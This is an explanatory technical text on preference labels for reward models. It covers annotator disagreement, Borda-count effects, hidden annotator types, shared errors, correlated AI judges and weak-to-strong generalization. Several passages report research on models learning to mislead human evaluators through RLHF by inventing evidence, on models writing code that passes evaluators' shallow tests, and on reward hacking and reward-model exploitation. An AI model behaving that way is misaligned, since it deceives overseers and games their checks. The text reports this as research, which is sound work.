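A developer can look for such patterns before choosing a method. Careful annotators could relabel a few hundred comparisons, and the developer could then check whether the original labels were wrong more often when the better response was shorter or plainer, or when the topic was specialised. If the error rate is about the same across all kinds of comparison, a constant ε is reasonable. If it exceeds one half for some recognisable kind, the developer needs new labels for those comparisons.

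## When annotators want different things

Corrections for wrong labels assume that every response has one true reward, which all careful annotators share. But an annotator who picks the 53-word necklace answer may simply prefer short answers, and would pick it again next week. If enough annotators differ in what they prefer, the labels come from several sets of rewards, and a single fitted reward has to combine them.

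### One fitted reward for two groups

Suppose 60% of annotators have a reward gap of 2 in favour of response A, and the other 40% have a gap of 6 in favour of response B. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model and nobody makes label errors. A label from a randomly chosen annotator then favours A with probability

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-6)\approx 0.529$$

Suppose 60% of annotators favor A by a reward gap of 2, and 40% favor B by a gap of 6. If each annotator's labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 52.9% of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels then puts A ahead by log(0.529/0.471), or about 0.12. But the average reward gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which puts B ahead. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.12 more precise.

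The two results differ because each label counts as one vote, however much the annotator cares. The smaller group already picks B 99.8% of the time, so increasing their gap from 6 to 60 would hardly change the fitted gap, even though it would move the average to −22.8.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example where it matters that annotators want different things. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and badly hurts the students who need it.

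*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) treats the average reward across user types as the right target for a single language model. That is reasonable if rewards measure how much is at stake for each person, but a Bradley–Terry gap of 6 only means that someone chooses very consistently, which they can do even when the choice is trivial. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

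### Why the fit follows the Borda count

With more than two responses, the fitted order can even contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. For n responses, and up to a constant factor, the count is

$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(\text{a random annotator prefers } a \text{ to } b)$$

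The theorem assumes unlimited labels and that every pair is equally likely to be compared. It holds because, at the maximum of the likelihood, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always votes according to their ranking:

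| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, which predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. If the larger group likes A far more than the other two responses, A also has the highest average reward. The fit can therefore rank the wrong response first even when the majority preference and the average reward favor the same one.

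The winner also depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. Without the comparison between B and C, the fit would put A ahead of both by 0.4. A would also win if the larger group of annotators falsely claimed to prefer C to B, because B's count would fall to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, although it probably matters more for users who vote on a product they rely on than for paid annotators.

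*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a language model trained with DPO follows the Borda count as well.

Fitting one reward to all annotators sometimes ranks responses in the same order as their average reward. It is enough that people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. Ordinary choice noise might meet this condition, but a taste for short answers doesn't, because it raises a person's reward for every short response at once.

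### What binary labels cannot reveal

If all annotators shared a gap of 0.12 in favour of A, they would produce the same share of votes as the 60/40 population. With one anonymous label from each person, no method can distinguish an average gap of +0.12 from one of −1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons alone can't always determine even which option has the higher average reward.

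Labels on many different pairs don't solve the problem. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features such as relevance and style, and that each person labels one pair. Suppose half the population has the weights β and the other half has the exact opposite, −β. If a pair has a gap of d for the first half, the share of labels that favour the first response is

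$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-d)=\tfrac12$$

Annotators split evenly on every pair whatever β is, just as they would if none of them cared about any of the features. The distribution of weights is therefore not identifiable, even with infinitely many annotators.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish annotators who disagree from annotators who have no preference. Suppose one group gives a long, a medium and a short answer rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group gives them −2, 0 and 2. Comparisons between any two of the answers split evenly. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{r}$, where r is its reward. The first group picks the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and the second group does the reverse. Together they pick the medium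 answer only 12% of the time, whereas a population with no preference would pick it 33% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and co-authors. With enough people, one choice from each person among three or more options is sufficient to identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the options' features vary freely around zero, that extreme weights are not too common, and that people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see. Developers would break the last condition if they sent all legal questions to lawyers. The result also depends on having the correct formula for three-way choices.

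A developer can instead collect many binary labels from each person and fit that person's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, because the number of labels needed grows with the number of parameters. But sorting people into a few types takes far fewer labels, and annotators often provide many. In MultiPref, for example, each annotator labeled roughly 180 pairs. In such datasets, much of the difficulty arises only if the developer discards the record of who gave each label.

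### Finding hidden types

Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, sorts annotators into K types and trains a language model for each. It uses expectation–maximisation, like the Dawid–Skene method, but the hidden quantity is each annotator's type instead of the right answer to each comparison. Let $\eta_k$ be the share of annotators of type k, and let $P_k$ be the probability that model k gives to a recorded choice. The expectation step estimates the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

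$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}$$

For example, suppose there are two equally common types, and the first model gives each of an annotator's three choices a probability of 0.8 while the second gives each 0.4. The products are 0.512 and 0.064, so the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 89%. The maximisation step sets each $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators and trains each model with DPO, weighting annotator i's choices by $\gamma_{ik}$.

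To test the advantage of three options, the researchers simulated people, each with one of three personalities, the first two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once between phrases that might describe them. The table shows how accurately the best of the trained models predicted each personality's choices.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
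| One DPO model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Offering three responses to choose from helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those possible with known personalities and more data. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in each choice, since picking one of three responses ranks it above two others.

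In a second test, simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 opinion-poll questions. EM-DPO's average accuracy was 73.5%, only slightly better than the 73.0% of a single DPO model.

A developer who can deploy only one model still has to combine the types. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, which is the reward the worst-served group loses by not having its own model. Compared with ordinary DPO, this cut the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on the poll data and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. The criterion protects small groups, but it also protects careless annotators if the method mistakes them for a type.

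### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Another approach keeps one model but has it output two numbers for each response: the mean of its reward across annotators, and a standard deviation that shows how much they differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a normal distribution for each reward. With means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

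$$P(\text{A})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Doubling every mean and standard deviation doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so every probability stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether annotators differ a lot about responses whose means are far apart or a little about responses whose means are close. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

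Siththaranjan and colleagues use $r^2$, the share of the total variance in reward that comes from differences between responses' mean rewards. Because $r^2$ is a ratio, rescaling the rewards doesn't change it. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The value was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected a conflict between the two standards without information about which standard each label followed. But $r^2$ also falls as choice noise increases, so a low value alone doesn't prove that annotators want different things.

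They also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. A model that estimated a full distribution of rewards, and scored each response by a very low point in it, did so in 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

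However, a normal distribution describes two opposed groups poorly. Because it is symmetric, the response that most annotators prefer always has the higher mean. In the 60/40 example, this model would also put A ahead.

### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding a second kind of label. For each response, an anchor label records whether its reward reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$, and another whether it reaches a high threshold $\tau_2$. One could think of these as "acceptable" and "good". If a share $q_k$ of rewards for a response reach threshold k, then

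$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right)$$

Write $z_k$ for $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The two thresholds give two equations:

$$\mu-\tau_1=s\,z_1,\qquad \mu-\tau_2=s\,z_2$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes μ and leaves $\tau_2-\tau_1=s(z_1-z_2)$, so

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of annotators call a response acceptable and 31% call it good, $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −0.5, so s and μ are both about 0.67. If 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, $z_1$ is about 0.5 and $z_2$ is 0, so s is about 2 and μ about 1. The second response has the higher average, but annotators disagree about it much more. A single threshold would not be enough to determine s and μ, because any s would fit with a suitable μ.

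In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, Fang and colleagues' model recovered both, while a model trained only on preferences did not. Real preference datasets rarely contain anchor labels, so the researchers had an existing reward model or an AI judge score every response. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with anchors from one of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three methods used soft labels.

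| Training data | Method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 78.3% | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance with anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% | 0.230 |
| HelpSteer2 | Bradley–Terry | 87.1% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mean and variance | 88.2% | 60.4% | 0.247 |
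| HelpSteer2 | Mean and variance with anchors | 87.6% | 61.3% | 0.229 |

The only large gain in accuracy was on RewardBench with MultiPref. This gain may have little to do with fixing the scale, because the anchors also supply the judge's assessment of every response. The judge alone scored 81.7% on RewardBench, and the competing methods had no access to its scores. Giving a Bradley–Terry model the same anchor labels would show how much of the gain comes from the extra supervision.

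The experiment also differs from the derivation, where $q_k$ is a share of people and $s$ therefore measures how much people differ. In the experiment, a single scorer assigns each response to one side of each threshold, so the anchors mainly help the network predict that scorer, and the resulting $s$ need not reflect human disagreement.

The anchors did help in reinforcement learning. The chatbot trained with the plain mean-and-variance model soon learned to exploit it, while training with anchors stayed stable. Using only half of the anchor labels hardly reduced accuracy.

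### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues examined how often real annotators disagree and whether reward models detect the disagreement. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are contested. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who used it never saw many of the contested pairs.

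Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and noted possible causes, often more than one per pair:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Another common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, at 20%, was that both responses refused the request but in different ways. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they don't report how often the same differences appear in pairs that annotators agreed on. If 40% of those pairs also differ noticeably in length, then length explains little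 of the disagreement.

Their result on reward models is more solid. Ideally, a reward model gives small reward gaps to contested pairs and large ones to agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so their gaps did not help identify contested pairs. Even when trained on every individual label, the models did not learn to predict from the text which pairs would divide annotators.

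Models that output a distribution did somewhat better. Those trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss reached an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but picked the preferred response only 53% and 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues improved on this loss by using the strength of each preference. They count a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These cutoffs also fix the reward scale, much as anchors do. The AUROC rose to 0.62 and 0.58, and accuracy was as good as the Bradley–Terry models'. A classifier trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.65, which is still too low to sort individual pairs reliably.

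AI judges have the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time. A benchmark that uses such a judge penalises developers who have chosen a cautious policy.

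### Several rewards in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer A, the functions that score A higher should have a combined weight of 0.6. Developers can train a language model on each function, then show users answers from several models, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

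The method needs no record of who gave which label. The true types of annotator can't be recovered from such data, so Halpern and colleagues look for any set of reward functions that matches the votes. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), but a small set can come close. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and use their true reward functions, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would be enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points or less.

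In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward function at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting sets matched the annotators' votes better than the best possible single reward function, but this comparison assumed that a single function predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split, so the set's advantage is that each function represents a consistent point of view that a chatbot can follow, rather than that the set predicts votes better.

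Some of those points of view may be artefacts. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, so choice noise and label errors look like additional opinions. In the 60/40 example, 52.9% of the labels favour A, so a calibrated set would give 52.9% of the weight to functions that prefer A, not 60%. They also prove that a developer can remove extreme functions with a limited loss of calibration. Doing so protects users from views that most people would reject, but it can also remove a legitimate minority view.

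### Is the disagreement error or information?

Developers have some reason to treat disagreement as error, since some disputes disappear once someone notices an overlooked fact, and many annotators give unstable answers. If a medical answer contains a wrong dose, a chatbot shouldn't be trained to give that dose 40% of the time just because 40% of annotators preferred the answer. But it is also a mistake to correct for error when annotators really do want different things. In the 60/40 example, assuming a flip rate of 20% would raise A's lead from 0.12 to 0.20, because the correction treats part of the vote for B as error.

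Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which evidence separates these cases. An evenly split vote can arise in at least three ways:

| Situation | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with own earlier label | Would decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice is random noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed groups with firm preferences | 50% | 100% | 0% |
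| Nobody has a preference, but all must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three situations. Having the same annotators label the same pairs again reveals the lasting disagreement in the second. In the 60/40 example, two random annotators would agree 50% of the time, but annotators would agree with their own earlier labels 87% of the time. If everyone shared a gap of 0.12, both rates would be 50%. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals the third situation.

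Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. If many annotators decline to choose, the developer should ask for more information. If few decline but lasting disagreement is high, the developer should personalise. Otherwise, the developer should treat the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels for each comparison and up to 64 repeats. For thresholds like those in the test, their guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated pairs of labels and 36,000 ordinary ones to classify one comparison with 95% confidence.

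No developer can afford that for individual comparisons, but developers can average the agreement rates over a category, such as pairs that differ mainly in length. With about 500 repeats, they could estimate a category's rate to within 4 or 5 percentage points.

Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement isn't always worth keeping, since people can repeat the same mistake. Once repeated labeling has shown that a disagreement is stable, someone has to check what it is about. If annotators disagree about a date or a calculation, the developer can find out who is right and remove the wrong labels. But removing the minority's labels when annotators disagree about length, tone or when to refuse is a choice about whom the chatbot should serve, and the developer should make it deliberately.

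## Errors that annotators share

A mistake that all annotators make counts as agreement, so the developer can't find it by rechecking the comparisons on which they disagree. Majority votes, reliability scores and corrections for a flip rate don't remove it either, because they all rely on annotators making their mistakes independently.

Suppose nine annotators each get 30% of comparisons wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 10% of comparisons, and with 25 annotators on about 2%. Suppose instead that something misleads all nine on the same 20% of comparisons, and that each also gets 12.5% of the rest wrong independently. Each annotator is still wrong 30% of the time, but the majority is wrong on 20.2% of comparisons, and adding more annotators who are misled in the same way cannot bring that below 20%.

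The second group would also look more reliable, because two of its annotators agree on 82.5% of comparisons, compared with 58% in the first group. The simple formula for converting agreement into a flip rate would put the second group's rate at about 10%, a third of the true rate.

### Position, style and false confidence

A tendency to favour the response shown first is the easiest shared error to remove. If every annotator sees the same response first, this tendency pushes all the votes on that pair the same way. The developer can turn it into ordinary noise by randomising the order separately for each annotator, so that it pushes votes in both directions.

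Position bias is usually small in human annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of 5.1% in favour of the second response, which may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the first model won 49.94% of 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government.

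AI judges are much more sensitive to order, as Jha's tests showed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they tended to favour the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the pair and the second if it came after. Different judges given the same prompt therefore tend to err in the same direction. The inconsistency fell by 44–65% when the judges were both allowed to answer "equal" and asked to reflect before choosing.

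In the same study, annotators preferred the longer summary in 74% of decided pairs, although the preferred summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that share fell to 57%. The drop may not be entirely due to bias, since a longer summary can also cover more of the article.

To measure such effects in human votes, Zilinskas and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

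$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings of the two chatbots, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their responses in some feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is the fitted effect of that feature. With formatting, length and vocabulary all in the model, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same lead in length with 8% higher odds. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. This effect is small for a single vote, but it doesn't average out over 100,000 votes, and the adjustment moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten ranks.

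The adjustment may remove credit for quality along with bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measures ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. Arena.ai, a larger chatbot arena, has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

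Confident false statements are harder to deal with because many annotators can't tell they are false. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers' choices gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. That gap predicts that the correct answer wins 51% of the time. Experts noticed far more of the errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) instructed a model to sound less assertive. Experts then found fewer factual errors in its answers, but crowd workers reported more.

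Training on human judgements can make shared errors worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model fitted to human evaluations. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators, who had three minutes per question, accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and nine evaluators voted independently, the majority would accept about 83% of the wrong answers, more than a single evaluator would. The time limit probably contributed, though crowd workers who label chatbot responses are often in a hurry too.

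### Factor-BT

If the developer knows about a bias in advance, the model can include it. Bugakova and colleagues do this with Factor-BT, which treats the bias as an alternative cause of the choice. Annotator k compares the rewards with probability $q_k$ and otherwise follows the bias:

$$P(\text{A}) = q_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(x\cdot b_k)$$

The vector x describes features that should not matter. Each entry is +1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. The vector $b_k$ represents how strongly the annotator reacts to each feature.

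An annotator with $q_k = 0.7$ might pick the first response 95% of the time in the remaining 30% of cases ($b = 3$). If A is better by a gap of 1, this annotator picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 53% when it comes second. Crowd-BT ignores the order and would estimate a flip rate of about 15%. Factor-BT can give more weight to votes that go against the bias. If the gap is known to be 1 but not which response is better, a vote for the second response is 2.6-to-1 evidence that it is better, while a vote for the first is only 1.7-to-1 evidence.

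The arena formula adds a small style term to every reward gap, so style hardly matters when one response is much better, whereas in Factor-BT the bias alone determines some votes, even on easy comparisons.

Factor-BT needs a record of the biasing feature for every label, and the feature has to vary. If the better response always came first, a preference for quality and a preference for the first position would predict the same votes. Factor-BT also needs a fair number of labels from each annotator. In a simulation with 40 labels per annotator, the fitted item scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores, but the fitted biases had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true biases.

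Bugakova and colleagues took real comparisons of how hard texts are to read and added an equal number of simulated annotators who always chose the first text. Only Factor-BT's accuracy held up. Factor-BT did less well on comparisons between pages of search results from Google and Yandex, when half the added annotators always chose the first page and the other half always chose Yandex. It still ranked the better system first, but Crowd-BT was steadier, and the researchers leave the reason open. One difficulty may be that every comparison was between Google and Yandex, which makes a bias toward Yandex hard to distinguish from better results from Yandex.

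The method can't help with errors nobody has thought of. It also doesn't suit length, which is sometimes a good reason to prefer a response.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Another approach is to search for wrong labels without assuming what causes them. RIME, a method for training simulated robots on preferences, treats labels as probably wrong if they strongly contradict its current reward model. This works for scattered errors. But if the errors all fall on one kind of comparison, the reward model may learn them, and RIME can then no longer detect them.

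Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on what the two clips show. They reversed 10–40% of the labels that a simulated teacher had computed from the true rewards. The table gives the total reward that three simulated robots earned when 30% of labels were reversed.

| Labels reversed | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
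|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly where the forces in the joints differ | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Mostly where the movements are similar | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Where the reward model is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Where movements are similar and the model uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The figures are averages of five runs, which often varied by more than 100, so only the large differences are meaningful. Patterned errors did more harm than random ones for the cheetah and the quadruped, but less for the walker. Patterned errors led to a lower reward than random errors in 65 of 96 cases, which covered eight patterns, three robots and four noise levels. Combinations of two patterns were usually the worst.

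Li and colleagues also tested three methods that don't filter out wrong labels: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. RIME, which does filter, failed to come first in 94% of the tests on the cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the quadruped. They conclude that methods without a filter often beat one with a filter. But four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, and RIME did clearly worse than that only on the cheetah. RUNE was the most stable of the four. SURF often did worst, plausibly because it labels extra data with its own reward model and so multiplies that model's mistakes.

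They then replaced the simulated teacher with AI judges that compared images. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the smallest judge got 46% of labels wrong, yet training went far better than with the same share of random errors, because most of the mistakes were on nearly identical images. A larger judge got only 7% wrong, but its errors did more harm than random ones. Each of the larger judges had only one run, so the evidence for that comparison is weak.

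### AI judges as annotators

An AI judge costs little and never gets tired, and a developer can easily collect a dozen opinions on each comparison. How much the extra opinions add depends on the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

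If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. Otherwise the result can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies. On 1,000 preference comparisons from RewardBench, ρ was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to 2.3. The panel's majority was right 92.7% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge reached 95.5%, but identifying that judge requires known answers.

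Unanimity among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. Kohli also tested the panel on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that items that are hard for everyone explain at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. The Dawid–Skene method, which weights judges by their estimated reliability, scored the same as a plain majority vote on RewardBench and slightly worse on the sentence task, as expected, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

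Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a somewhat larger difference between model families, with an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, so asking the same model again with a new prompt adds very little. People also share errors, but less. By a rough estimate, ten human labels in Kohli's sentence tasks were equivalent to four to six independent ones.

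Agreement rates alone are poor evidence of shared error. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three AI judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. Shared mistakes could produce these rates, but so could fully independent errors, with flip rates of 11% for the judges and 24% for the people. The paper's stronger evidence is that all three judges favoured the second response, although the order was random.

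### Can a strong model outdo weak labels?

A model trained on an annotator's labels can become more accurate than the annotator. This can happen when the annotator's mistakes are random, because the model can't predict them and learns mainly what the correct labels have in common. But a capable model can also learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on true labels the student recovered. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 70% with true labels, a student that reaches 61% has recovered 10% of the gap. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% and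 almost never more than 20%. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires true labels.

Later results on preferences are better. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on labels from teachers with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, using six public datasets. The Llama student beat its teacher on all six, by 1 to 5 percentage points, and the Qwen student beat its teacher on three. They then added a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. With the penalty, the students beat their teachers in eleven of the twelve cases and matched them in the other.

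Le and colleagues stress that such gains can fail on other datasets. In their own tests on unfamiliar data, however, the students outperformed their teachers in 22 of 24 cases, even without the penalty. The students' accuracy in these tests was 6.4 points below the best achievable, but weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. The rest of the shortfall also appeared in models trained on the datasets' original labels.

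*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives two conditions for a gain: the teacher must be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and the student must not train so long that it fits the teacher's errors. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tune a weak model on a small set of human labels and use its confidence scores when it labels data for a stronger one. This should help with comparisons the weak model is unsure about, but not with its confident mistakes.

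Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports the highest figure. Two researchers spent a week on a chat preference dataset and recovered 23% of the gap between a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. A team of AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. The agents could use a server that scored their attempts, which a developer with only weak labels would not have. Anthropic also reports kinds of reward hacking it had not anticipated. The results vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

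Le and colleagues took the "true" labels in their experiments from the preference datasets. If the annotators who supplied those labels all accepted the same confidently stated falsehood, a student that makes the same mistake counts as correct. The experiments show that a student can overcome the errors of a small model, but they can't show that it overcomes errors the annotators, human or AI, have in common.

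### Finding errors that everyone makes

Tests such as swapping the order of two summaries can reveal a suspected bias even if nobody knows the right answers. Zarei and colleagues point out that a judge that picks a different summary after the swap must be wrong at least once, whichever is better.

Finding errors that no annotator suspects requires information from outside the group, such as a small sample labelled by experts. The sample should include comparisons on which the annotators were unanimous, because checking only disputed ones would miss these errors. In Kohli's data, about 200 items with known answers were enough for a stable estimate of how many independent votes a panel was worth. If 9% of unanimous labels were wrong, checking 200 of them would estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

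Expert labels can reveal a shared error only if the experts don't make it too. In *Style Over Substance*, experts were better than crowd workers at spotting false statements, but they favoured long answers more strongly. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes. A sample from such experts would reveal the crowd workers' factual errors, but it could make their bias towards long answers look like good judgement.

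Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write programs, whose correctness can be tested without relying on anyone's taste. Their evaluators were students who had ten minutes per program and typically checked it with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Training raised the share of its programs that the students approved by 14 percentage points, but the full set of tests, 34 per problem on average, showed that the programs were correct barely more often than before.

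## How the estimates change as labels accumulate

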